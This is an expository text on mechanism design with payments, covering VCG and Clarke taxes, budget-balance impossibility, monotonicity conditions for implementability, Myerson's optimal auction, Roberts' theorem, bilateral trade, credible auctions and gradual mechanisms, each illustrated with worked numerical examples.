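The median rule and similar rules require preferences of a particular kind. If agents can also pay or receive money, truthful rules exist however agents value the possible decisions. The best known is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973.

From here on, f selects only the decision, such as whether to build a bridge, and the payments are separate. Agent i's type is her valuation vᵢ, which assigns a monetary value vᵢ(a) to each decision a. Her payoff is vᵢ(a) − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the amount she pays, negative if she receives money. Economists call such payoffs quasi-linear. Under this assumption, a dollar matters equally to her whatever the decision and however much she has already paid. Nehama (2019), in *Almost Quasi-linear Utilities in Disguise*, points out that this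 can fail when people are short of cash, respond to changes in their wealth or dislike risk.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments

Suppose f selects the decision with the largest total value, which in this setting is the efficient one. Let agent i pay

pᵢ(v) = hᵢ(v₋ᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(f(v)),

where hᵢ can be any function of the others' reports. She receives the others' reported value for the decision and pays an amount that her own report cannot affect. If her true valuation is vᵢ, her payoff from a decision a is

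vᵢ(a) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a) − hᵢ(v₋ᵢ).

The first two terms sum to the total value of a, computed from her true valuation and the others' reports. If she reports truthfully, f selects the decision that maximizes this total. A lie cannot increase it, so reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy.

Clarke's version sets hᵢ equal to the largest total value the others could have without agent i. Her payment is then

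pᵢ(v) = maxₐ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(f(v)),

which is the loss she causes the others by taking part. It is never negative, and it is zero if her report does not change the decision. In the sale of one object to Ada, Ben and Clara, who value it at 10, 7 and 4, the others get nothing when Ada wins and would have had a value of 7 without her. She therefore pays 7, as in the second-price auction.

Suppose the three are deciding whether to build a bridge. After each pays a fixed share of the construction cost, Ada would gain 30, Ben would gain 20 and Clara would lose 40. Their total gain is 10, so the town builds it.

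| | Value of the bridge | Others' total with the bridge | Others' best total without her or him | Clarke tax | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30 | −20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Ben | 20 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Clara | −40 | 50 | 50 | 0 | −40 |

Ada pays 20 because, without her, the town would not build the bridge and Ben and Clara would avoid a combined loss of 20. Clara could stop the project by reporting a loss of more than 50, but she would then pay a tax of 50 to avoid a loss of 40.

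The town collects 30 in taxes on a project with a total gain of 10. If the money leaves the group, the three residents are 20 worse off in total than if nobody had proposed a bridge. The town could return the money in equal shares of 10, but Ada would then have a reason to lie. If she reports 21 instead of 30, the town still builds the bridge and her own tax is still 20. Ben's tax rises from 10 to 19, because the others' combined reported loss is now 19. The town collects 39, and Ada's share rises to 13.

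### Why the budget does not balance

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that essentially only VCG payments make an efficient rule truthful, so other payments cannot avoid this problem. The menu argument shows why when the only question is whether to build. Ada's report can affect her payment only through the decision, so she faces one price if the town builds and another if it does not. Let S be the others' total value for the bridge. Efficiency requires the town to build exactly when her value exceeds −S, so she must pay exactly −S more if the town builds than if it does not. VCG payments have this difference, and the only remaining freedom is the lump sum hᵢ, which depends on the others' reports.

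It follows that the budget cannot always balance. Suppose only Ada and Ben are involved, with values x and y, and their payments must add up to zero. Substituting the VCG formula gives

h_A(y) + h_B(x) = max(x + y, 0).

Let each value be either 10 or −10. If both are 10, the right-hand side is 20. In the other three cases it is zero. Adding the equations for the two mixed cases gives

h_A(10) + h_B(10) + h_A(−10) + h_B(−10) = 0.

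But the first two terms add up to 20 and the last two to zero, so no functions h_A and h_B can satisfy all four equations. Efficiency, dominant strategies and a balanced budget therefore cannot all hold here.

Efficiency, dominant-strategy honesty and a balanced budget are compatible for some narrower sets of valuations, such as the squared losses of the thermostat example when three people share the office. If their ideal temperatures are 18, 21 and 24, the efficient temperature is the mean, 21. If each person pays the sum of the others' losses, the payments are 9, 18 and 9. For any three ideals, the payments add up to two-thirds of the sum of the squared gaps between each pair of ideals. The office can therefore refund each person two-thirds of the squared gap between the other two people's ideals. The refunds here are 6, 24 and 6, which add up to the 36 collected. Nobody's report affects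 her own refund, so honesty remains dominant.

For the bridge, the designer has to give up efficiency, a balanced budget or truth-telling as a dominant strategy. Schwartz and Wen note that the "expected externality" mechanism is efficient and balances the budget, but only in Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Each person pays according to the average effect of her report on the others, so the mechanism depends on the probabilities of the types.

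### Which rules can payments support?

A designer may not want the decision with the largest total value. Dobzinski and Nisan's *Multi-unit auctions* mentions low revenue and heavy computation as reasons to look for alternatives to VCG. A rule f is implementable if some payments make honest reporting a dominant strategy.

Fix the others' reports, and suppose f selects a when Ada's valuation is v and b when it is v′. Let p(a) and p(b) be her payments in the two cases. Honesty requires

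v(a) − p(a) ≥ v(b) − p(b) and v′(b) − p(b) ≥ v′(a) − p(a).

Adding the two inequalities eliminates the payments:

v′(b) − v′(a) ≥ v(b) − v(a).

This condition is weak monotonicity. If a change in Ada's valuation moves the decision from a to b, her value for b minus her value for a must not have fallen.

The condition rules out the egalitarian rule, which selects the decision whose worst-off person has the highest value. Suppose Ben values a at 8 and b at 7. If Ada values them at 5 and 10, the lowest values are 5 for a and 7 for b, so the rule selects b. If Ada values them at 20 and 26, the lowest values are 8 and 7, so the rule selects a, although she now prefers b by 6 instead of 5. Ada will report the first pair of values truthfully only if b costs her at most 5 more than a, and the second pair only if b costs her at least 6 more. No payments can meet both requirements, so none can make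 the rule truthful.

Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006), in *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation*, give an example in which weak monotonicity holds but suitable payments still do not exist. An agent has three possible types and can get any of three outcomes, here different offices:

| | No office | Small office | Large office | The rule gives her |
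|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 55 | 70 | no office |
| Type 2 | 0 | 60 | 85 | the small office |
| Type 3 | 0 | 40 | 75 | the large office |

Every pair of types satisfies the condition. For example, type 3 values moving from the small office to the large one at 35, and type 2 values it at 25. With the price of having no office set at zero, the small office must cost at least 55, or type 1 would claim it. The large office must cost at least 25 more than the small one, or type 2 would claim it. So the large office costs at least 80, and type 3, who values it at 75, would rather have no office.

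Jean-Charles Rochet gave the exact condition in 1987. Take any finite list of types v₁, …, vₖ, to which the rule assigns the outcomes a₁, …, aₖ. If each type takes the next type's outcome, and the last type takes the first one's, the total value must not rise:

v₁(a₁) + v₂(a₂) + … + vₖ(aₖ) ≥ v₁(a₂) + v₂(a₃) + … + vₖ(a₁).

This condition is called cyclic monotonicity. A rule is implementable if and only if the condition holds for every such list and all reports by the others. With two types, it reduces to weak monotonicity. In the office example, the left-hand side is 0 + 60 + 75 = 135 and the right-hand side is 55 + 85 + 0 = 140.

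The condition is necessary because the payments cancel when we add the honesty inequalities around the cycle. It is also sufficient, because we can use it to construct the prices. For each pair of outcomes, we find the smallest amount by which the second's price must exceed the first's to keep everyone who should get the first from claiming the second. We then set the price of one starting outcome to zero and give every other outcome the largest sum of these amounts along any chain from the start to that outcome. The largest sum exists because, under cyclic monotonicity, going round a loop never adds to the sum. The office example violates this condition. The loop from no office to the small office, the large office and back adds 55 + 25 − 75 = 5 each time, so the prices would rise without limit.

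Checking every finite list is much harder than checking pairs. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that checking pairs is enough in many auctions of several objects if the rule does not use lotteries. Bidders may value the bundles in any way, as long as no bundle is worth less than one it contains. Michael Saks and Lan Yu extended the result in 2005 to every convex set of types, meaning a set that contains all weighted averages of its members.

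The office example shows why averages matter. The mixture with weights 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24 on the three types values the small office at 53 and the large one at 76. If the set of types were convex, the rule would have to give this type something too, and each possibility violates weak monotonicity:

- No office is impossible, because type 3 gets the large office and values it at only 75.
- The small office is impossible, because type 1 values it at 55 and gets nothing.
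- The large office is impossible, because type 2 values the step up from the small office at 25, this type values it at 23, and type 2 gets only the small office.

Bikhchandani and colleagues report that weak monotonicity does not always guarantee suitable payments for a rule that assigns lotteries over outcomes. *Monotonicity and Implementability*, by Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues, shows that it does if the set of types is convex and the rule uses only finitely many different lotteries. The paper also proves a converse for types described by two or more numbers, provided that a rule's probabilities may add up to less than one. If the set of types is still not convex after its boundary points are added, some monotone rule on it has no suitable payments.

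### Threshold payments

Weak monotonicity is simple when an agent's type is a single number v, such as her value for winning an object, and losing is worth zero. If she wins with a value of v, she must also win with any higher value. So for any given reports by the others, she wins if her value is above some threshold c and loses if it is below c.

If losers pay nothing, the threshold c also determines the winner's payment. The price can't exceed c, because everyone with a value above c must be willing to pay it. It can't be less than c either, because then some people with values below c would want to win. The winner therefore pays c, the lowest value with which she would still have won.

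For example, a seller who wants to favour Clara's local firm could double her bid before comparing it with the others. If Ada, Ben and Clara bid 10, 7 and 4, Ada beats Clara's adjusted bid of 8 and pays 8. If Clara instead bids 6, she wins with an adjusted bid of 12 and pays 5, the bid at which she would have tied with Ada. Bidding one's value is still a dominant strategy for everyone.

If the rule uses lotteries, a bidder's probability q(v) of winning must never fall as v rises. Her expected payment is then

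p(v) = v·q(v) − ∫₀ᵛ q(z) dz,

again assuming that a bidder with a value of zero pays nothing. Each increase in the probability of winning costs her as much as it is worth to the type at which the increase occurs.

### The auction that raises the most money

In 1981 Roger Myerson used this kind of result to find the auction with the highest expected revenue. Suppose Ada and Ben have independent values, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If Ada faces a threshold of c, she wins with probability 1 − c and pays c, so the seller expects c(1 − c) from her. This equals the integral of 2v − 1 from c to 1, the range of values with which she wins. The expected revenue of a truthful auction in which losers pay nothing is therefore the expected value of 2v − 1, where v is the winner's value and 2v − 1 is replaced by zero if nobody wins.

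The seller maximises this by giving the object to the bidder with the higher value if 2v − 1 is positive, and keeping it otherwise. This rule satisfies monotonicity, and its thresholds give a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2. There are three cases:

- Both values exceed 1/2 with probability 1/4. The price is the lower value, which is 2/3 on average, so this case contributes 1/6.
- Exactly one value exceeds 1/2 with probability 1/2. The price is 1/2, so this case contributes 1/4.
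- Neither exceeds 1/2 with probability 1/4, and the seller keeps the object.

The expected revenue is 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12, compared with 1/3 without a reserve price. The reserve price raises revenue but reduces efficiency, since a quarter of the time the object stays with a seller who has no use for it.

The seller needs to know the distribution of values to choose the reserve price, but the bidders do not. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, considers sellers who lack this knowledge. If n bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution, a second-price auction without a reserve price yields at least 1 − 1/n of the optimal revenue, under a standard regularity condition. With two bidders, the auction is guaranteed to yield at least half of the optimal revenue, and in the uniform example it yields four-fifths.

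### Roberts' theorem

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 how far payments can take a designer when valuations are unrestricted, so that an agent may assign any real number to any decision. Suppose there are finitely many decisions, at least three, and f selects each of them for some valuations. If f is implementable, there are weights λᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero, and a fixed bonus κ(a) for each decision such that f always selects a decision with the largest value of

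λ₁v₁(a) + … + λₙvₙ(a) + κ(a).

Such a rule is an affine maximiser. Conversely, a weighted version of the VCG formula makes these rules truthful for every agent with a positive weight. She pays

pᵢ = hᵢ(v₋ᵢ) − (1/λᵢ)·[Σⱼ≠ᵢ λⱼvⱼ(a) + κ(a)],

where a is the chosen decision. An agent with no weight pays an amount that does not depend on her report, and her report must not affect how the rule breaks ties.

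The same formulas also work when there are two possible decisions. In the bridge example, suppose Clara's weight is 2 and the others' weights are 1. The weighted total is 30 + 20 − 80 = −30, so the town does not build the bridge. Without Clara, the weighted total would be 50, so she pays 50/2 = 25 and avoids a loss of 40. With equal weights, the town could instead stop the project by attaching a bonus of −15 to the bridge, perhaps to protect the river.

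Roberts' theorem is the counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for settings with payments. A dictatorship is an affine maximiser that gives one agent all the weight and has no bonuses. Without payments, a designer with at least three attainable outcomes can choose only which agent is the dictator. With payments, she can give every agent whatever weight she chooses and favour particular decisions with bonuses, but she still cannot use the egalitarian rule.

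With only two possible decisions, the designer is not limited to affine maximisers. For example, the town could build the bridge only if every resident gains from it. This rule is not an affine maximiser, but it satisfies weak monotonicity and is truthful even without payments.

The theorem also assumes that people could have any valuations. In an auction, people usually care only about what they get themselves, and an extra object does them no harm. These restrictions rule out most of the valuations the theorem requires, so auctions allow a wider class of truthful rules, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out.

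Limits on the size of the values can also matter. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, describe a rule for two agents and three decisions, with all values between 0 and 1. It selects the decision with the largest total value after subtracting 1.5 from the total for a, with one exception. If Ada prefers c to b by at least 0.5 and Ben prefers b to c by at least 0.5, it selects c. So when Ada prefers c to b by 0.5 and Ben prefers b to c by 0.9, the rule selects c, although b has a higher total. Suitable payments make the rule truthful, but it is not an affine maximiser. Mishra and Sen proved that when each agent's values can be any numbers in some open interval, every implementable rule that treats all decisions alike maximises a weighted total.

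Nehama extended Roberts' theorem beyond quasi-linear payoffs. An agent's preferences need only match a quasi-linear payoff above some threshold. The designer need not be able to transfer money between agents, but she must have some continuous way to fine each agent, which may differ from one agent to the next.

### Trade between a buyer and a seller

Suppose a seller values an object at 0.2 and a buyer values it at 0.8. Under VCG, the buyer pays 0.2 and the seller receives 0.8, so someone else has to supply 0.6, which is the entire gain from the trade. *Robust Trading Mechanisms* (Hagerty and Rogerson, 1987) shows that without outside money, essentially the only mechanisms with dominant strategies are posted prices, where trade takes place if both sides accept a price set in advance.

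The proof is short if the mechanism uses no lotteries, nobody pays anything when there is no trade, and neither side can lose by taking part. The buyer's price cannot depend on her own report, and the seller's cannot depend on his. Suppose trade occurs for the pairs (s, b) and (s′, b′), where the seller's value comes first and s is no higher than s′. By monotonicity, trade also occurs for (s, b′), because the seller is at least as willing to sell as in (s′, b′). The pairs (s, b) and (s, b′) differ only in the buyer's report, so the buyer pays the same price in both. The pairs (s, b′) and (s′, b′) differ only in the seller's report, so the seller receives the same price in both. The buyer always pays what the seller receives, so all three prices are equal. Every trade is therefore at the same price, and the threshold argument shows that trade occurs whenever the seller's value is below that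 price and the buyer's is above it.

Čopič and Ponsatí (2016), in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, proved the result for mechanisms with lotteries, without the technical conditions in the original. In their example, traders with values s < b between 0 and 1 trade at the midpoint of their values with probability b − s. With values of 0.2 and 0.8, they trade at 0.5 with probability 0.6. This mechanism gives each trader the same expected payoff as a price drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, even though it appears to adapt to the reports. Such a price falls between 0.2 and 0.8 with probability 0.6, and is then 0.5 on average. Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021), in *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*, extended the result for mechanisms without lotteries to trade in several goods.

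The conclusion depends on exact budget balance. Letting the mechanism charge the buyer more than it pays the seller and destroy the difference does not help without lotteries. Suppose such a mechanism trades when the seller's and buyer's values are (0, 1) and when they are (2, 3). By monotonicity, it also trades at (0, 3). The buyer then pays at most 1, because she would also have traded with a value of 1, and the seller receives at least 2, because he would also have traded with a value of 2. The mechanism therefore loses at least 1.

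A lottery can avoid the loss by trading less often in the first two cases. In *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, Schwartz and Wen (2018) found a mechanism of this kind with larger expected gains from trade than any posted price. In *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026) proved that the traders can still be better off by an arbitrarily large factor after the destroyed money is subtracted. But they also proved that no dominant-strategy mechanism without a subsidy can guarantee any fixed share of the full gains from trade for all distributions of the two values.

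Part of this loss comes from insisting on dominant strategies. Hartline analyses a procedure in which a coin toss decides whether the buyer or the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The proposer has no dominant strategy, because her best offer depends on what she believes about the other side. Yet every equilibrium achieves at least half of the gains from the best mechanism tailored to the distributions of values, and the designer does not need to know those distributions. A posted price chosen without knowing them can easily fall outside the range between the two values, and Hartline reports that no truthful direct mechanism that is independent of the distributions guarantees any fixed share of those gains.

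## Why direct truthful mechanisms are hard to use

A designer who wants agents to have dominant strategies can, by the revelation principle, consider only mechanisms in which each agent submits one complete report of their type. Few auctioneers use such mechanisms. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, call practical uses of Vickrey's design "rare at best", while auction houses have long sold by rising bids. Agents may not know their types or may find them hard to report, auctioneers may not keep their promises, and bidders may fail to recognize a dominant strategy when they have one.

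### The length of a report

Suppose an auctioneer sells m different goods through the VCG mechanism. A bidder may value two goods together at more or less than the sum of their separate values, so her type contains a value for every nonempty bundle, or 2ᵐ − 1 numbers. That is 7 numbers for three goods, but 1,048,575 for 20 goods, which would take her 12 days to report at one number per second.

Most of these numbers do not matter, but which ones do depends on the other bidders. A designer who asks for them in steps can leave out the rest. Suppose Ada, Ben and Clara inherit 20 paintings. Ada chooses ten, Ben chooses five of the ten she leaves, and Clara gets the last five. This procedure is a serial dictatorship over bundles, so it is strategy-proof if each heir cares only about the paintings they receive.

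In the direct mechanism, Ben has to report before he knows which paintings Ada will leave. He must rank all 15,504 bundles of five paintings, because any two bundles contain at most ten paintings in total and Ada might leave him a choice between them. If he waits for her choice, he only has to name five paintings. With 40 paintings, of which Ada takes 20 and Ben ten, he would have to rank 847,660,528 bundles in the direct mechanism but name only ten paintings in the sequential version.

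Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, proved that a designer can sometimes reduce communication and computation from an exponential amount to a linear one by using several steps instead of one.

They also questioned whether the designer should insist on truthful mechanisms. Conitzer (2006), in *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*, gives an example in which Ada and Ben need a committee of k people from a group where some pairs quarrel. Call a committee harmonious if it contains no such pair. Ben gets 2 from a committee that is not harmonious and 0 from one that is. Ada may have a favourite committee, and only she knows which. Her payoffs are:

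| | Harmonious | Not harmonious |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's favourite | 4 | 3 |
| Any other committee | 1 | 0 |

Without payments or lotteries, the truthful mechanism with the highest expected total payoff gives Ada her favourite if she has one. If she has none, the designer must choose a harmonious committee whenever one exists, since Ada would otherwise falsely name one as her favourite. Finding a harmonious committee is NP-hard.

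Suppose the designer instead picks a quarrelling committee, which is easy to find, whenever Ada reports no favourite. Ada can now gain by naming a harmonious committee, but she has to find one herself. If she does, the total payoff is 1, as under the best truthful mechanism. If she fails, Ben gets 2 and the total is higher. The designer thus avoids the hard computation without lowering the total payoff. Conitzer chose the payoffs to make this work. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, and in a small group Ada could try every committee.

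*Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) points out that truthful reporting stops being an equilibrium when sending one's whole type is too burdensome. Agents may also not know their types at the start, so *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation* (Larson and Sandholm, 2004) treats the work of finding out their preferences as part of their strategy.

Suppose a painting is worth between 6 and 10 to Ada, with all values equally likely, and an expert will tell her the exact value for a fee of 0.2. If the highest rival bid is 8, the advice is worth 0.5 to her on average, because it lets her buy only when the painting is worth more than 8. If the highest rival bid is 5 or 12, she would make the same decision without the expert. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, she no longer has a dominant strategy, because whether she should pay for the advice depends on her rivals' bids. In a clock auction,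 she can wait until the price reaches 6 before deciding whether to pay, and she saves the fee if her rivals quit earlier.

### Trusting the auctioneer

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the seller learns the most the winner would have paid. If Ada bids 10 and owes 7, the seller knows she would have paid another 3. In a clock auction, the seller learns only that her value is at least 7.

Bidders may worry about who else will use the valuations they report. *Credible Mechanisms* (Akbarpour and Li, 2018) gives the example of a mobile operator whose rivals could exploit its valuation of a spectrum band. Ausubel and Milgrom note that governments have faced public anger when buyers of state assets paid much less than their announced maximum, and that this can lead to cancelled or renegotiated sales.

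The auctioneer can also use the information herself by telling Ada that the second-highest bid was 9.99. One auctioneer in Connecticut admitted charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when it was much higher than the next bid. Some sellers of online advertising raise the minimum price after they have seen the bids.

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, define when an auctioneer has no reason to cheat. They imagine that she telephones the bidders one at a time. Each bidder knows what she and the auctioneer said to each other, whether she won and what she paid. Let S be the conduct the auctioneer promised, S′ some other conduct, and oᵢ everything that bidder i observes. The departure S′ is safe if, for every type profile t and every bidder i, there are types t̂₋ᵢ of the other bidders such that

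oᵢ(S′, t) = oᵢ(S, (tᵢ, t̂₋ᵢ)).

A departure is safe if everything each bidder sees is consistent with the auctioneer keeping her promise. A mechanism is credible if no safe departure gives her a higher expected payoff than keeping it. The second-price auction is not credible, because the auctioneer can raise the price by claiming that Ben bid 9.99, and the winner cannot rule out that he did.

Akbarpour and Li apply this definition to the sale of one object when the bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution, under the regularity condition of Myerson's theory. An auction is optimal if it raises the highest expected revenue, and static if each bidder acts once, without knowing what the others have done. They proved that no optimal auction in which only the winner pays is static, strategy-proof and credible at once. Each pair of these properties leads to a familiar format,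 with a reserve price:

| | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | yes | no | yes |
| Second-price auction | yes | yes | no |
| Ascending auction | no | yes | yes |

For a bidder in an optimal auction to have a dominant strategy, the price she pays must depend on her rivals' types. In a static auction, the auctioneer sees all the bids before naming the price, so he can charge the highest price the winner would believe. He cannot do this if the winner's own bid sets the price, but bidders then have a reason to bid less than their values.

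The ascending auction avoids this because the auctioneer never learns the winner's value. Suppose Ada's value is 0.9, Ben's is 0.6, and the auctioneer knows only that both are drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The optimal reserve price is 1/2. When Ben quits at 0.6, the auctioneer could pretend that he is still bidding and let the price rise to q. She knows only that Ada's value is above 0.6, so Ada will still be bidding at q with probability (1 − q)/0.4. The expected revenue is q(1 − q)/0.4, which is 0.6 if the auctioneer stops at once, 0.525 if she continues to 0.7, and even less after that, so she does best to stop at once. With sealed bids, she would have seen Ada's 0.9 and could have charged almost that much without risking the sale.

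This result requires the reserve price. Without it, if Ben had quit at 0.3, continuing to 0.5 would have raised expected revenue from 0.3 to about 0.36.

The trilemma depends on private communication. If all bidders announce their bids publicly and simultaneously, the auctioneer cannot misstate the second-highest one. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira et al., 2020) uses cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes whose contents the sender cannot change later. With them, two rounds are enough for an optimal, strategy-proof and credible auction for a certain class of value distributions. Advertising auctions that must finish within milliseconds may not have time for an ascending price.

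### Mistakes

Bidders who trust the auctioneer may still fail to play their dominant strategy. *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values* (Levin, Kagel and Harstad, 1987) reports laboratory auctions in which subjects bid more than their values under the sealed-bid second-price rule, so prices persistently exceeded the predicted ones. Prices in ascending auctions came much closer to the prediction. *Bidder Behaviour in First-, Second- and Third-Price Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1993) describes the difference between the two formats as systematic.

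Experience may do little to correct overbidding, because small overbids rarely lose money. Suppose Ben's value is 7 and his two rivals' bids are uniformly distributed between 0 and 10. If he bids 8, he loses money only when the highest rival bid is between 7 and 8, which happens 15% of the time. This costs him about 0.08 per auction on average, compared with an expected profit of 1.14 from bidding 7.

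Bidders may also find the argument for honesty hard to follow. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, considers a bidder with a value of $3.50 in an auction where bids are whole dollars from 0 to 7 and a tie for first place means no sale. Her dominant bid is $4. To see that $4 is better than $7, she has to consider highest rival bids of $4, $5 and $6 and work out that $7 would win at a loss in each case. Li's obviously strategy-proof mechanisms spare agents this kind of reasoning.

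People also misreport when the stakes are high. Zhang cites Rees-Jones (2018) and Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2021), who found misreporting among applicants in matching markets that use deferred acceptance. Rees-Jones studied the match that assigns American medical graduates to hospital residencies. Applicants may be tempted to leave out a popular hospital because it will probably reject them, but this is a mistake because a rejection does not hurt their chances elsewhere.

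Laboratory evidence is easier to interpret than evidence from such markets, because experimenters assign the values and can see every misreport. Field researchers have to infer applicants' true preferences. But laboratory stakes are smaller, so the field studies are useful evidence that misreporting persists even when careers depend on the outcome.

### Low revenue, collusion and false names

Ausubel and Milgrom's main complaints about VCG apply even when everyone understands the rules and the auctioneer is honest. They note that buyers have used other bundle auctions for school milk in Chile and bus routes in London, so complexity alone does not explain why VCG is rare.

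In their leading example, a government sells two spectrum licences. Ada wants only the pair and values it at $2 billion. Ben and Clara each want only one licence and value it at $2 billion. VCG assigns the licences to Ben and Clara. The other bidders' total value would be $2 billion without Ben and is still $2 billion with him, so he causes them no loss and pays nothing. The same is true of Clara. The government therefore receives nothing, whereas it would have received $2 billion if Clara had stayed away.

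Losing bidders can exploit this. Suppose Ben and Clara each value a licence at only $0.5 billion. If everyone is honest, Ada wins both licences. But if Ben and Clara each bid $2 billion, they win and pay nothing. Ben could do the same alone if he wanted both licences and could register under two names. Dominance does not prevent either trick, because it only guarantees that a bidder acting alone under one name cannot gain by lying.

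Bidders in VCG may also have no dominant strategy when their budgets are limited. Suppose Ada values one licence at $1 billion and two at $2 billion, but cannot bid more than $1.2 billion. Ben bids $0.8 billion for one licence. If Clara bids nothing, Ada does best to win both licences, which requires bidding less than $0.4 billion for a single licence. If Clara bids $1.1 billion for one licence, Ada does best to win one, which requires bidding more than $0.8 billion for it. She can afford the $0.8 billion she would pay in either case, but her best bid depends on Clara's.

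The problems with revenue, collusion and false names disappear if the goods are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a higher price for one good never reduces the demand for another. In the first example, if Ada valued either licence alone at $1 billion, Ben and Clara would pay $1 billion each. Ausubel and Milgrom proved that this condition is essentially necessary. If bidders may have any additive values and some other values that violate the condition, all three problems can occur.

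### The classical reply

Better explanations can prevent some mistakes without changing the mechanism. Zhang suggests showing bidders comparisons between neighbouring bids. In the example above, bids of $4 and $5 have different results only when the highest rival bid is $4, in which case bidding $5 wins the auction at a loss of 50 cents. Repeating this comparison leads the bidder step by step from $7 down to $4. In one experiment, showing people how their sealed bids played out on a rising clock closed about half the gap in honest bidding between the sealed-bid and clock auctions.

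On eBay, a buyer can enter a maximum price and let the site's software bid for her, much like the proxies in the proof of the revelation principle. Ausubel and Milgrom take the popularity of such services as evidence that privacy concerns are not always decisive, and they add that encryption now makes it possible to verify a result without revealing the bids. However, a buyer who gives her maximum to the auctioneer's own software has to trust the auctioneer just as a sealed bidder does. She also still has to work out what the goods are worth to her.

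Long reports are a harder problem, but *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (2012) describes multistage procedures such as ascending auctions as largely within the spirit of direct mechanisms. These procedures still elicit preferences, but a part at a time.

The classical theorists can also reply that the principle was never a recommendation to use direct mechanisms. *A Revelation Principle* (1993) says that people often mistake it for a sufficient condition for implementation when it is only a necessary one. In the spectrum example, essentially only VCG payments make an efficient rule truthful. By the principle, every sequential mechanism that is efficient, has dominant strategies and neither charges nor pays losing bidders must therefore charge the VCG prices. An ascending auction with these three properties would also give Ben and Clara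 their licences for nothing, so a government that wants them to pay must give up one of the properties.

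## When truth-telling stays dominant in a sequential mechanism

Suppose Ada and Ben bid one after the other in a second-price auction. Ada values the object at 10 and bids first, and Ben sees her bid. He plans to bid 12 if she bids 10, and 0 otherwise. Ada loses if she bids her value, but if she bids 9 or 11, she wins, pays nothing and gains 10. Bidding her value is therefore no longer a dominant strategy for her, even though the winner and the price depend on the bids exactly as in the sealed-bid auction.

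This plan could cost Ben money, because he would pay 10 for an object that he may value at only 7. But he can also give Ada a reason to misreport without risking a loss. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak, 2022) describes a bidder who answers a bid of 10 with 9 and any other bid with 0. If Ben's value is 7, he can modify this strategy by bidding 7 when Ada bids less than 7, 9 when she bids 10, and 0 otherwise. Each of these is a best reply to the bid he has seen. Yet Ada gains only 1 by bidding her value and gains 10 by bidding 11.

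With sealed bids, Ben could not carry out either plan. But bidders in a clock auction also learn about one another's moves, and staying in until the price reaches one's value is still dominant. A designer who wants a sequential mechanism therefore has to know which information participants can learn while truth-telling stays dominant.

### Gradual mechanisms

Wang and Zheng (2025), in *On the Dominance of Truth-telling in Gradual Mechanisms*, answer this question for mechanisms in which agents reveal their types little by little. Let Sᵢ be the set of types that agent i has not yet ruled out, initially Tᵢ. On her turn, she sees a partition of Sᵢ and picks one of its sets. A truthful agent picks the set that contains her type. The mechanism can end only when f selects the same outcome for every type profile consistent with the reports. For example, in a clock auction with whole-dollar prices,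 staying in at a price of 5 means reporting a value above 5, and leaving means reporting a value of exactly 5.

Any sequential mechanism with dominant strategies becomes a gradual one if the designer removes the actions that no type would take and labels each remaining action with the types that take it.

Three kinds of change connect every gradual mechanism to the direct mechanism for the same function. Suppose Ada and Ben choose among L, M and R, which lie on a line. The outcome is L if both want L, R if both want R, and M otherwise.

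- **Splitting** adds a question at the end. If Ada has reported M, the outcome is M, so the mechanism may ask Ben only whether he wants M. Splitting makes it also ask him whether he wants L or R.
- **Coalescing** merges two questions to the same agent if she learns nothing between them. If Ada answers "M or not?" and later "L or R?" without hearing anything about Ben, a single question with three answers can replace the two.
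- **Illuminating** shows an agent something about the others' reports before she answers. For example, Ben might learn whether Ada reported M.

Splitting does not affect incentives, because the answer to the added question cannot change the outcome. Coalescing does not affect them either, because an agent who learns nothing between two questions can plan the same combinations of answers as before. Illuminating gives an agent new strategies, because she can now make her report depend on what she has seen. The others' truthful strategies must be best against these new strategies too.

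One can reduce any gradual mechanism to the direct mechanism by splitting, coalescing and undoing illuminations. Truth-telling is dominant in the direct mechanism if f is strategy-proof. Wang and Zheng conclude that truth-telling is dominant in the gradual mechanism if and only if each illumination undone in the reduction preserves the agents' incentives.

When an illumination lets Ben learn something about Ada's report, truth-telling stays dominant for her only if it is at least as good for her as any lie that Ben can now tell apart from the truth. With everyone else's strategies held fixed, this must be true even if Ben reports one type after the truth and another after the lie.

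The vote between Ada and Ben passes this test. Suppose Ada wants L most and R least. If she reports truthfully, the result is L or M, depending on Ben. If she reports M, the result is M, and if she reports R, it is M or R. The worst she can get by telling the truth is M, which is also the best she can get by lying, so truth-telling stays dominant for her even if Ben sees her report before he votes.

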